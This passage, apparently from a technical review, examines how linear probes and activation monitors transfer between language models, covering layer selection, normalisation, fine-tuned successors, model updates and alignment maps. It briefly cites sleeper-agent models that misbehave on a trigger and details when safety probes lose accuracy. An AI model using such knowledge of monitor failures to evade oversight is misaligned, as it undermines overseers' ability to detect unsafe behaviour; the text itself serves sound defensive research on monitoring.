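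Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, so the 81 pairs act like fewer independent draws. This reduces the inflation but does not remove it, since the best of even ten independent draws would be about 0.56. A larger test set also reduces it. With 500 examples of each class, the best of 81 independent pairs would average about 0.54.

Sadeghi and Becker avoided the problem by fixing the depth in advance and using the sweep only as a check. Their layer's score was within 0.006 of the best layer's for every model and property, even when they chose each layer's probe direction on one half of the held-out data and scored it on the other half.

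If the researcher uses the data to choose a layer, *nested selection* keeps that choice separate from the test. An outer loop sets aside one part of the data for testing. An inner loop splits the rest again to compare the layers and select the best one. The researcher trains the probe at that layer before evaluating it on the test part, then repeats the whole procedure with each part as the test set in turn.

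Tsatsos gives a worked example using XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts containing the same words. He sorted the prompts into eight groups, keeping harmless prompts with their unsafe counterparts, and used each group once as the test set. To choose a layer, he fitted a difference-of-means direction at every layer on six of the other seven groups and scored it on the seventh, rotating until each of the seven had been used for scoring. He then trained the logistic probe on all seven groups at the layer with the best average score. Keeping counterparts together also matters when choosing the layer, because otherwise a layer could score best merely because its direction was fitted on prompts with the same words.

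In a cross-model test, the inner loop has to choose both the source layer and the target layer, and any null test has to repeat that choice. If the inner loop uses target labels, the AUROC is still unbiased, but it measures transfer to a model for which labels already exist. To estimate how a probe would do on a model without labels, the researcher can choose the source layer using source labels and the target layer by relative depth or SVCCA.

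Nested selection evaluates a selection procedure, not a particular layer, and the selected layer can change from fold to fold. In Tsatsos's study it ranged from 12 to 23 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 27 to 45 for Qwen2.5-14B. A working monitor needs one layer, so he also took the median of the selected layers for each model family, for example layer 17 for Llama. He used every XSTest group to choose that median, so an XSTest score at the fixed layer is no longer strictly nested. He did not use his second test set, 2,474 prompts from other sources, to choose the layer.

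## Normalising activations before comparing them

Activations from well-matched layers can still differ greatly in size. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker studied, activation vectors have lengths of about 10 in Llama-3.1-8B, 40 in Qwen3.5-9B and 40,000 in Gemma-3-12B. The within-class variances quoted earlier correspond to standard deviations of about 0.1 per coordinate in Llama and 63 to 84 in Gemma. These differences affect what a probe or an alignment map learns, but they are not evidence of whether the models represent truthfulness similarly.

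Scale also varies within a single model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that at most four of the roughly 40,000 activations Llama-2-7B computes at one layer for a short text were "massive", often several orders of magnitude above the median. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) traces such values in Llama, GPT-2 and Qwen models to the feed-forward block of the first layer. The residual stream then carries most of them to later layers.

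Redesigning the network does not easily remove massive activations. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) describes small models with a separate, protected channel for the information used to predict the next token. The huge values reappeared in that channel, at a fixed coordinate and at the start token. Leaving the start token out when computing means and standard deviations is therefore sensible, since one value there could dominate a coordinate's statistics.

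### Centring and standardisation

*Centring* subtracts the mean activation μ, computed over a set of texts:

h′ = h − μ

Subtracting the mean activation removes the part that is the same for every input. A probe with an unpenalised offset can produce the same scores with or without this step, because the offset can adjust for the shift. The offset of an affine map can do the same, and Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to unnormalised activations.

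Centring matters for methods that have no offset. A rotation, for example, leaves the origin fixed, so it cannot undo a shift. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, also needs centred data, because otherwise its first component may point towards the mean. *PRISM* (2026), a study of transferring steering directions from a small model to a larger sibling, centres each model's activations, keeps their top principal components and fits a ridge map between the two sets of components.

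*Standardisation* also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation σⱼ over the same texts:

h′ⱼ = (hⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ

Standardising gives every coordinate a variance of 1, so none dominates merely because its values are large. Correlations between coordinates remain. According to *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), most earlier work trained probes on raw activations. The study standardised them because variances differed substantially between layers, which can make probes numerically harder to fit and comparisons between layers less reliable. It computed the means and standard deviations on the training set and reused them for validation and testing, so the test examples did not influence the probe.

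A standardised probe with weights v and offset b is still a linear probe on the raw activations. Its raw weights and offset are

wⱼ = vⱼ/σⱼ and b_raw = b − Σⱼ vⱼμⱼ/σⱼ

Suppose two coordinates have means 10 and 0.5 and standard deviations 100 and 0.1, and a probe on the standardised activations has weights (2, 1) and offset 0. The equivalent probe on the raw activations has weights (0.02, 10) and offset −5.2. The activation (110, 0.6) lies one standard deviation above the mean on both coordinates, so the standardised probe scores it 2 + 1 = 3. The raw probe gives 2.2 + 6 − 5.2, which is also 3. The first weight is twice the second in the standardised probe but a five-hundredth of it in the raw probe, so two probes' weights must be in the same coordinates before they are compared.

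### Whitening

*Whitening* removes correlations as well. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the usual formula is

h′ = Σ^(−1/2)(h − μ)

The whitened activations have a variance of 1 in every direction, and no two coordinates correlate.

Whitening can greatly improve a difference-of-means probe. When whitening uses the within-class covariance Σ, the difference between the whitened class means is equivalent to the Fisher discriminant on the raw activations. Sadeghi and Becker found that the plain mean difference in Gemma reached an AUROC of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, compared with 0.97 and 0.98 after a regularised covariance adjustment. If Gemma's plain mean difference performed poorly in another model, a researcher might blame the transfer, even though the probe hardly worked in Gemma either.

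Whitening also simplifies the search for an alignment map. Suppose an invertible affine map relates two models exactly, so that h_B = Gh_A + c. Their covariances then satisfy Σ_B = GΣ_AGᵀ, and the matrix that takes A's whitened activations to B's is

Q = Σ_B^(−1/2) G Σ_A^(1/2)

Multiplying Q by its transpose gives QQᵀ = I, so Q only rotates or reflects. After whitening, a Procrustes map can therefore align any two models that an invertible affine map could align.

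However, whitening magnifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and these may contain little but noise. With fewer examples than coordinates, some directions have no measured variance, so the formula divides by zero. To limit these problems when connecting several language models to a shared space, Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, standardise each model's activations and adjust the variances before whitening. They replace the variance eₖ along each principal direction with eₖ + 0.01ē, where ē is the average variance. Standardisation makes ē about 1, so whitening magnifies even a direction with no variance by at most a factor of about 10. They also estimate the statistics from some 200,000 activations per model, far more than most labelled datasets provide.

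### Scaling to unit length

Dividing an activation by its own length leaves only its direction:

h′ = h/‖h‖

Scaling each activation vector to unit length needs no statistics from other inputs and removes the difference between lengths of 10 and 40,000 in one step. But it divides each input by a different number, so it is not an affine map and can change the order of the probe's scores. With probe weights w = (1, 0), the raw activations (3, 4) and (2, 0) score 3 and 2, but after scaling they score 0.6 and 1. The probe also loses any information about the property that the length carries.

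Very large coordinates are a particular problem when scaling vectors to unit length. The vector (1000, 3, 4) becomes almost exactly (1, 0, 0), so the other coordinates barely affect the score. Standardising first avoids this. Kim and colleagues apply unit scaling only at the end, after normalising the activations and mapping them into the shared space. Like unit scaling, angular distances to reference inputs ignore vector length.

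Scaling each input separately also complicates transfer through a fitted map. Chen and colleagues fitted affine maps to raw activations to transfer sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into many features. The published autoencoders for GPT-2 used LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean of an activation's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation. Chen and colleagues could not fold this step into an affine map, so they trained their own autoencoders for GPT-2.

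### Normalisation changes what a penalty does

Centring, standardisation and full whitening are all affine maps so, as with the alignment maps earlier, a linear probe on the normalised activations is also a linear probe on the raw ones. They are also invertible, so every linear probe on the raw activations has a counterpart on the normalised ones with identical scores. If an unpenalised logistic regression has a best solution, it therefore produces the same scores before and after normalisation.

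A penalty on the size of the weights breaks this equivalence, because the two counterparts usually have weight vectors of different lengths. Written in terms of the raw weights w, the penalty becomes:

- α Σⱼ wⱼ² for a probe trained on raw activations
- α Σⱼ σⱼ²wⱼ² for a probe trained on standardised activations
- α wᵀΣw, or α times the variance of the score, for a probe trained on fully whitened activations

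On raw activations, regularisation penalises a probe less for using coordinates with a large spread. For the score to rise by 1 when a coordinate rises by one standard deviation σ, the weight must be 1/σ, which adds a penalty of α/σ². At each model's average variance, this penalty is 100α in Llama and at most 0.00025α in Gemma, a ratio of at least 400,000. The same α could shrink a Llama probe's weights towards zero and leave a Gemma probe almost unconstrained. Standardising the activations makes the penalty α in both models, and setting α in proportion to each model's variance has a similar effect.

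Dropping the penalty does not solve the problem when there are fewer examples than coordinates. A linear probe can then usually separate the training classes perfectly, so the unpenalised fit has no finite solution. Sadeghi and Becker note that as the penalty approaches zero, the probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the classes. A margin is a distance, so rescaling the coordinates changes which direction has the widest margin.

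Alignment maps fitted by ridge regression depend on scale too. Rescaling an input coordinate changes how strongly the penalty limits the map's use of it. Rescaling the output coordinates makes no real difference at a fixed penalty, since ridge regression fits each output separately. But if a researcher chooses the penalty by the total error on held-out text, a few huge output coordinates may determine the choice. A Procrustes map fits all coordinates together, so large ones can determine most of the rotation.

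### Source or target statistics

A probe trained on standardised activations uses the source model's means and standard deviations. The strict option is to standardise the target model's activations with those same values. This is equivalent to applying the same weights and offset to both models' raw activations, so any shift or change of scale in the target can make the probe less accurate. Tsatsos tested his probes this way.

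The alternative is to standardise the target's activations with the target's own statistics. In effect, this puts the following map in front of the source's raw probe, with S for source and T for target:

hⱼ → μⱼ,S + σⱼ,S(hⱼ − μⱼ,T)/σⱼ,T

Estimating the normalisation map requires unlabelled activations from the target model, but they don't need to be paired with source activations for the same inputs. If a source probe works on the normalised activations, that is evidence for label-free alignment rather than direct transfer, because the researcher has already adjusted the target to resemble the source. The map adjusts each coordinate separately, so it cannot correct a rotation. For unrelated models, it is only a first step before fitting a fuller map.

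For example, a probe might score three negative examples −3, −2 and −1 in the source model, and three positive ones 1, 2 and 3. A threshold of 0 classifies all six correctly. In the target model, every score is 4 higher, so the negatives score 1, 2 and 3 and the positives 5, 6 and 7. The same threshold now labels every example positive, and accuracy falls to 50%. AUROC stays at 1 because every positive example still scores above every negative one. Subtracting the target's mean score of 4 restores accuracy to 100%.

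Something similar may have happened in Tsatsos's experiment. At their default threshold of zero, his base-model probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts in his second test set. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68%, although AUROC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042. A general rise in scores would produce this pattern, but so could a change in their spread. He did not test whether normalising with the target model's own statistics would have corrected this.

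Target statistics can also introduce errors. Suppose the target gives the same scores as the source, but nine-tenths of its unlabelled texts are negative. The average score is then 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.6. Subtracting it raises every score by 1.6, so the negative examples at −3, −2 and −1 move to −1.4, −0.4 and 0.6, and a third of the negatives are now wrongly classified as positive. Computing both models' statistics on the same neutral texts avoids this.

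Kim and colleagues normalised the target model, OLMo-2-7B, with its own statistics, which they estimated from unlabelled text. They then fitted its connection to the shared space and applied probes trained on four other models. AUROC averaged 0.959 over nine properties. A single classifier distinguishing the nine kinds of text was 95.4% accurate without recalibration, so the scores were comparable across models as well as correctly ordered. However, the nine kinds of text came mostly from different datasets, which makes them easier to distinguish. Kim and colleagues had also screened out models that were hard to align, and their connection includes a small nonlinear network, so the result does not show how much the normalisation contributed.

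### Comparing directions in different coordinates

Researchers often report the cosine between two models' directions alongside the transferred AUROC. Unlike the AUROC of a fixed probe, this cosine depends heavily on the scale of the coordinates. For example, the directions (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.9999 because of their large first coordinate, even though they are perpendicular in the other two. If noise flips the sign of the first coordinate in one of them, the cosine becomes −0.9999.

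Tsatsos compared the direction from safe to unsafe prompts in each base model with the corresponding direction in its distilled successor. The table gives the average cosine similarity under three conventions.

| Base model | Both divided by the base model's standard deviations | Each divided by its own standard deviations | Raw (range across folds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.820 | 0.825 | 0.875 (0.63 to 0.99) |
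| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.818 | 0.826 | 0.911 (0.84 to 0.99) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.855 | 0.859 | 0.912 (0.75 to 1.00) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.868 | 0.976 (0.92 to 1.00) |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the raw angle ranged from about 8° to 51° depending on which prompts Tsatsos held out. He attributes this variation to a few very large coordinates and does not interpret the raw cosines. The scaled cosines were much more stable, and switching between the two kinds of scaling changed them by at most 0.013 at the selected layers. He prefers scaling both models by the base model's standard deviations, which keeps the two directions in one coordinate system.

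Rewriting a standardised probe in raw coordinates divides each weight by its coordinate's standard deviation, so the largest coordinates get smaller weights instead of dominating. The raw cosines between the base and distilled models' own probes were therefore steadier, averaging 0.67 to 0.77. They are lower than the cosines in the table, but this doesn't prove that the models differ more than the table suggests, because two penalised probes can differ even when the underlying directions agree.

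### The last layer may already be normalised

Many transformers apply a final normalisation between the last layer and the output head. In Llama and Qwen models this is *RMS normalisation*, which divides an activation by the root mean square of its coordinates and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. Some software returns the last layer's activations with this normalisation applied, but the other layers' activations without it.

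Tsatsos found that the Llama and Qwen2 code in Hugging Face's transformers library, version 5.19.0, returns a list of L + 1 entries for a model with L layers. Entry 0 is the embedding, entries 1 to L − 1 are the raw residual stream after each layer, and entry L has passed through the final normalisation. Hugging Face's documentation page *Model outputs* says that some models process the last hidden state further before returning it, so the convention can differ between models. The software company Modular offers normalised activations as a separate option in its library.

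A sweep over layers can therefore show a sudden change at the last layer caused by the software. The problem is worse if one model's last layer is paired with an earlier layer of another, because only the last layer's activations have been normalised. In Tsatsos's study, one fold for Qwen2.5-Math-7B selected the last layer. Recording the last block's output before the final normalisation makes it comparable with the other layers.

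## Applying a probe unchanged to another model of the same width

Direct transfer, which uses no map between the models, can work only if the target model represents the property along a similar direction in the same coordinates. It generally fails between independently trained models, even when they share an architecture and training data. It often works between models descended from the same base model, but even a small update can make a probe unreliable.

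### Llama and Mistral

Bakker and Louizos found the chance-level transfer between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with probes trained at layer 25 of 32 in each model's chat version. They used multiple-choice questions from three trivia datasets, each in a two-option and a four-option version. One set of probes predicted which option the model would choose, and another predicted which option was correct. Two kinds of probe, six dataset versions and two directions of transfer gave 24 combinations.

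Probes applied unchanged to another model averaged an AUROC of 0.480, while probes applied to the model they were trained on averaged 0.966 across all six models in the study. For the correct option alone, the transferred probes averaged about 0.44.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Llama's probe for the correct option scored 0.196 on Mistral, so it mostly ranked the examples backwards. Llama's probe for the chosen option scored 0.695 on Mistral, and Mistral's scored 0.673 on Llama, with standard errors of 0.17 and 0.16 over three random seeds. A researcher who tried only this dataset with one seed could easily have reported partial transfer.

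A likely reason for the spread is that activations vary mostly along a few directions. A transferred weight vector can line up with one of them by chance, and the sign of that alignment is also random. So a single AUROC well above 0.5 is weak evidence of shared coordinates unless it recurs across seeds and datasets.

Probes for unsafe replies did no better. On two safety datasets, raw transfer between the same models gave AUROCs from 0.444 to 0.558, averaging 0.497. Using distances to reference inputs raised the trivia average for this pair to 0.940.

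### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Llama and Mistral have different developers, training data and tokenisers, any of which might explain the failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) removed these differences by comparing nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small language model of width 512. The copies share an architecture and training data but started from different random weights.

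McCann transferred sparse autoencoders instead of probes. An autoencoder's encoder turns an activation into a list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. The encoder computes each strength using a weight vector, much as a probe computes its output, so a change of coordinates should affect both encoders and probes. McCann scored the reconstructions by *explained variance*, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always predicting the average activation.

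McCann applied the autoencoder unchanged to a model trained with another seed. Its average explained variance ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 across seven places in the network. From the third layer onwards it was negative, meaning the reconstructions were worse than if the autoencoder had ignored its input. McCann then fitted a Procrustes map, the best alignment using only rotation and reflection, on one batch of activations, and explained variance rose to between 0.85 and 0.99.

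The size of the fitted rotation R tells us how far the coordinates agree. In d dimensions, its distance from the identity matrix I satisfies

‖R − I‖² = 2d − 2 tr(R)

where tr(R) is the sum of the diagonal entries. If coordinate 17 in one seed had no special relation to coordinate 17 in another, and likewise for the rest, the trace would be near zero and the distance near √1024 = 32. The measured average was 31.99.

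McCann goes further and concludes that R is a uniformly random rotation. In a LessWrong post about the work, *Features of SAEs are universal*, McCann singles out this claim as needing scrutiny, and it conflicts with another of the results. McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and matched their decoder directions without rotating them. The best matches had an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 at intermediate layers. If the seeds' coordinates differed by a random rotation, the best match among about 4,000 features in 512 dimensions would typically have a cosine of only about 0.16. The cosines may be high because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training, but McCann does not test this.

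High explained variance is also weaker evidence about individual features than it seems. In a much smaller model trained to match brackets, McCann fed an autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations, and explained variance was still 0.94 to 0.98. Good reconstruction after a rotation may therefore show only that the main directions of variance line up. For Pythia, McCann also correlated each feature's strength across seeds. The average rose from at most 0.08 before the rotation to between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, so many individual features still did not match. A probe depends on one direction, so it could transfer as well as the reconstruction did or as poorly as many of the features did. The experiment shows that raw coordinates fail across seeds, but it doesn't show how well a rotated probe would work.

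The coordinates can also change within one training run. McCann applied an autoencoder across two checkpoints of Pythia-70m, at steps 3,000 and 143,000. Explained variance was −0.86 without a rotation and 0.73 with one. The rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, which implies an average diagonal entry of about 0.72, compared with roughly zero across seeds. The coordinates had therefore drifted but were still clearly related. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints at one layer, and McCann calls it the most doubtful part of the study.

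### Models descended from one base

Fine-tuning begins from the base model's weights, so a successor starts with the base model's coordinates. Tsatsos tested how well probes still work after fine-tuning. DeepSeek made the four distilled successors he tested, using 800,000 training samples prepared with its larger model R1, and the base models' own developers made the four chat successors.

The table gives the results on XSTest. The rotation is the angle between the two models' safety directions, each of which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The retained share in the last column is calculated from the two AUROCs before it.

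| Base model (AUROC of its own probe) | Successor | Rotation | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (0.878) | Distilled | 34.9° | 0.875 | 0.881 | 98% |
| | Chat | 33.6° | 0.872 | 0.899 | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (0.908) | Distilled | 35.1° | 0.897 | 0.930 | 92% |
| | Chat | 24.2° | 0.925 | 0.948 | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (0.899) | Distilled | 31.2° | 0.903 | 0.923 | 95% |
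| | Chat | 17.4° | 0.926 | 0.951 | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B (0.931) | Distilled | 30.5° | 0.942 | 0.958 | 97% |
| | Chat | 17.1° | 0.938 | 0.948 | 98% |

Moving the probe from base to successor changed its AUROC by between −0.011 and +0.027. Tsatsos calls the accuracy similar but does not claim equivalence, because the confidence intervals allow for losses of up to about 0.045 and are probably too narrow. When he applied a difference-of-means direction at every layer of every network, the largest loss was 0.030, so choosing the best layer did not create the result.

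On his second test set, drawn mainly from the OR-Bench benchmark, the transferred probe's AUROC was 0.011 to 0.053 higher on the chat models than on the base models. On the chat version of Llama, it rose from 0.669 to 0.693, but a probe trained on that model reached 0.752. The retained share was 77%, the lowest of the eight successors. The highest was 112%, for the chat version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where the transferred probe outperformed the model's own probe. Some of these scores reflect prompt wording, which a text-only classifier can also use.

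Tsatsos also reviews earlier studies that had similar results. On Mistral-7B, sparse autoencoders trained on the base model worked almost as well on the chat model as those trained on the chat model itself, but this was not true on Gemma 2B. Anthropic researchers built "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present, and detected the misbehaviour with a difference-of-means direction. The direction transferred between sleeper agents with the same base model but not between those with different base models.

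Tsatsos tested whether distillation affects safety in particular by constructing 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety. He sorted the XSTest prompts into eight groups by type. Each of the 35 ways to split these groups into two sets of four gave one label. The other three labels were whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. The control directions rotated about as much as the safety direction. In three families the safety direction rotated slightly more than the directions from all 35 splits, and in the fourth slightly less, with differences in cosine of about 0.01. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in every family.

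Distillation therefore seems to turn many directions at once. But the 35 splits all combine the same eight group averages, so their directions span at most seven dimensions and the splits are not 35 independent checks.

Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, can leave activations almost unchanged. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that the activations of models trained this way had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 after distillation. The base probe's AUROC changed by at most 0.002 on these models. He left them out of the main study because they had changed too little to test a probe's robustness.

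Other reinforcement-learning runs change more. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, followed a probe that identifies which of several items in a prompt belongs to a given entity. During reinforcement learning, the accuracy of a probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at the end reached 0.792, recovering about half the loss. They caution that this does not show whether the direction rotated or information was lost.

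### How much separation a rotation should cost

A rotation of 35° sounds large for so small a change in AUROC. Tsatsos works out what to expect from an idealised case in which the scores of both classes are Gaussian with the same standard deviation σ. Let d′ be the distance between the class means in units of σ. The difference between a random positive score and a random negative one is then Gaussian too, with mean d′σ and standard deviation √2 σ. AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

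AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

Now suppose the activations of each class form a round Gaussian cloud, with the same spread in every direction. The best probe points from one class mean to the other. Projecting the activations onto a probe at an angle θ to that line multiplies the distance between the means by cos θ and leaves the spread unchanged, so the separation d′ is also multiplied by cos θ.

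For the distilled Llama model, the calculation runs as follows:

- The transferred AUROC of 0.897 gives d′ = √2 × 1.265 = 1.79.
- The own probe's AUROC of 0.930 gives d′ = √2 × 1.476 = 2.09.
- The transferred probe keeps 1.79/2.09, or about 0.86, of the separation.
- The rotation predicts cos 35.1° = 0.82.
- The retained share of AUROC is 0.397/0.430 = 0.92.

Tsatsos reports a share of separation of 0.88. He calculated the share for each of the eight test folds and then averaged the results, whereas 0.86 is calculated from his averaged AUROCs. The two figures differ because Φ⁻¹ is nonlinear and because an average of ratios generally differs from the ratio of the averages. The difference is small compared with the ±0.19 interval around his figure.

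The retained share is higher because AUROC flattens out as it approaches 1. Increasing d′ from 1.79 to 2.09 raises the separation by 17% but the AUROC above chance by only 8%. A probe that keeps 0.86 of the separation has a retained share of about 0.86 when the own probe's AUROC is 0.60, and 0.97 when it is 0.99. When AUROC is close to 1, a high retained share can therefore hide a noticeable loss of separation.

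The prediction of 0.82 could be too low because real activations do not vary equally in all directions. Suppose the class means differ by (1, 0) in the base model and by (1, 0.7) in the successor, a rotation of 35°, and the probe is w = (1, 0). If the variance within each class is 1 in both directions, the best probe on the successor achieves d′ = √1.49 = 1.22. The old probe still achieves 1, which is 82% of that, as the cosine predicts. But if the variance in the second direction is 9, the new difference in that direction is small relative to the noise. The best probe then achieves only √(1 + 0.49/9) = 1.03, and the old probe achieves 97% of that, even though the angle is still 35°.

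On all four distilled models, the transferred probe kept 6 to 16 percentage points more separation than the cosine predicts. The evidence is weak, though, because only one of the four intervals excludes zero, and for the chat models the difference was positive in two families and negative in two. Tsatsos treats the pattern as exploratory.

The formula also shows why these experiments were unlikely to reveal a link between rotation and accuracy. When the own AUROC is 0.93, the round-cloud model predicts a transferred AUROC of 0.92 after a rotation of 17°, 0.89 after 35° and 0.77 after 60°. Tsatsos's intervals for the change in AUROC are as wide as ±0.042, so he could easily have missed the difference of about 0.03 between 17° and 35°. His finding that the angle did not predict the change therefore applies only to a range of angles that should have little effect.

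### Routine updates to a deployed model

Developers also modify models already in use, and a monitor may have to keep working after each change. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on the chat models Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates were forms of *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. The others used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that learns only a small addition to the weights, or *QLoRA*, which trains such an addition on a quantised model.

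The experiment covered combinations of the two models, twelve updates, four properties, six layers and five probes trained on different subsamples of the data. Some quantised versions of Gemma were unavailable, which left 2,520 combinations to test.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit or 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
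| Weight-only quantisation | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA, kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Large drops occurred in about 2% of all quantised cells and in 43% to 54% of fine-tuned ones. The contrast is clear, but the number of cells overstates the evidence because the cells are not independent. Merging a LoRA addition gives almost the same model as keeping it separate, and the probes failed in nearly the same cells for both versions. The five probes in each set also share most of their training data. The fine-tuning results therefore come from four training recipes applied to two models.

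The frequency of large drops depended as much on the property being probed as on the update. Across all updates, large drops occurred in 57% of cells for personal information in a text, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for the safe and unsafe prompts of XSTest. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information, which may have changed the features that the personal-information probe used.

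When Duan retrained the probe on the updated model in 42 cells, the median recovery was 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan then tested a label-free repair, aligning the updated model with the original, on a separate grid of 216 cells. Of these, 105 did not need repair, and the alignment repaired all of the other 111.

A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUROC or brought the score above 0.70. This standard is lenient, and the actual scores exceeded it. For personal information, the best maps reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on shuffled pairs made the probes much worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations.

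Duan could also partly predict which probes would fail before testing them on the updated model. The predictors used the probe's original accuracy, its layer, the type of update and the geometry of the original activations. For types of update that were not in the predictors' training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average over past results.

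### Why the studies differ

Tsatsos's probes still worked after distillation on 800,000 samples, but Duan's often failed after a much lighter form of fine-tuning. The amount of training is evidently a poor predictor of whether a probe will still work.

The choice of property explains part of the difference. Tsatsos tested only unsafe requests, mainly on XSTest, which was Duan's most stable case. Fifty of Duan's 630 XSTest cells had large drops. Even if all fifty came from fine-tuning, they would make up 12% of the fine-tuned XSTest cells, compared with at least 82% for personal information.

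The fixed threshold of 0.05 exaggerates this contrast. Before the update, Duan's XSTest probes had a median AUROC of 0.993, and the probes for personal information had 0.848. By the formula for d′, a drop of 0.05 removes about 35% of the separation for XSTest but only 19% for personal information. The contrast remains after this correction, because the median changes correspond to losses of roughly 8% for XSTest and 31% for personal information.

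But probe performance on XSTest is not always stable. Bakker and Louizos repeated the test on this dataset with chat versions of Qwen2.5-3B and 7B, which they fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests using only 256 or 512 examples. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.10 on the smaller model and by 0.05 to 0.08 on the larger one, averaged over the same six layers that Duan used. Quantisation alone lowered AUROC by at most 0.036. The median change on XSTest in Duan's study was only −0.005, so the details of the fine-tuning must matter too.

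The token positions a probe reads may be another factor. Duan used the activation at the last token of a chat-format prompt, immediately before the model replies, while Tsatsos averaged activations over the last eight tokens of plain text. Fine-tuning that changes how a model begins its replies might alter the last position most, and averaging would dilute the effect. In a check of 12 cells, Duan also found a larger drop when probes read the model's response (−0.082) than when they read the prompt (−0.030).

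The timing of the update could also matter. Tsatsos's probes came from base models, while Duan's came from chat models that then received further training. According to *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025), the direction associated with refusing requests drifts throughout instruction fine-tuning, most of all in its early stages, so even a short round of training could move a direction considerably.

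Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. One test would be to apply Tsatsos's procedure to Duan's fine-tuned models, first with plain text and averaged tokens, then with the chat format and the last token. If the drops appeared only in the second condition, the input format or the choice of tokens would be responsible. If they appeared in both, fine-tuning would be the more likely cause.

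## Matching dimensions with a fitted linear map

A probe trained on Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so it cannot score an activation from Qwen2.5-3B, which has only 2,048 coordinates. Giving both models the same number of coordinates is easy, but making those coordinates correspond usually requires paired activations, which are recorded from both models on the same inputs. Below, A is the source model, on which the researcher trained the probe, and B is the target model.

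### Equal widths without matching axes

*Zero-padding* adds zeros to the narrower model's activations until the widths match, so (3, 1) becomes (3, 1, 0). It needs no data and preserves all distances and angles. But a probe trained on A then applies its weight for coordinate 17 to coordinate 17 of B, and these coordinates are no more likely to correspond than in independently trained models of equal width.

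In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2023) padded activations where widths differed. To test what happens without further alignment, they trained linear classifiers on the outputs of text encoders and applied them to other encoders. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, the classifiers averaged 73% accuracy on their own encoder and 25% on the others, which is what guessing would give.

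*Random projection* multiplies each activation by a matrix of random numbers that reduces it to k coordinates. If the matrix entries are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1/k, squared lengths stay the same on average. The typical error is √(2/k), or about 4% for k = 1,024, so the projection mostly preserves distances between inputs. But the new axes are random mixtures of the old ones, and A's mixtures don't correspond to B's. Matching the two models therefore still requires a fitted map, though projecting first can reduce the computation needed to fit it.

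Running principal component analysis (PCA) separately on each model is more misleading because the outputs look comparable. PCA numbers each model's components in order of variance. Suppose a text's topic causes the most variation in A and sentiment the second most, while in B the order is reversed. A sentiment probe on A puts its weight on component 2, which tracks topic in B. Even if the order agrees, the sign of each component is arbitrary, and one flipped sign can turn an AUROC of 0.9 into 0.1.

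Separate PCAs match the two models' axes, up to sign, if B's activations are an exact rotation of A's and no two components have equal variance. Real models are unlikely to meet these conditions, so separate PCA is at best a first step before fitting a map between the two sets of components. It can also discard the property if the property lies along a direction with little variance.

### Ridge regression and Procrustes maps

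Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the centred activations of A and B on input i. Two matrices summarise everything the fits below need:

C = Σ aᵢbᵢᵀ and S = Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ

C records how A's coordinates vary with B's, and S how B's coordinates vary with one another.

*Ridge regression* looks for the matrix M that best predicts A's activations from B's, with a penalty α on large entries:

minimise Σ ‖aᵢ − Mbᵢ‖² + α‖M‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives M(S + αI) = C, and therefore

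M = C(S + αI)⁻¹

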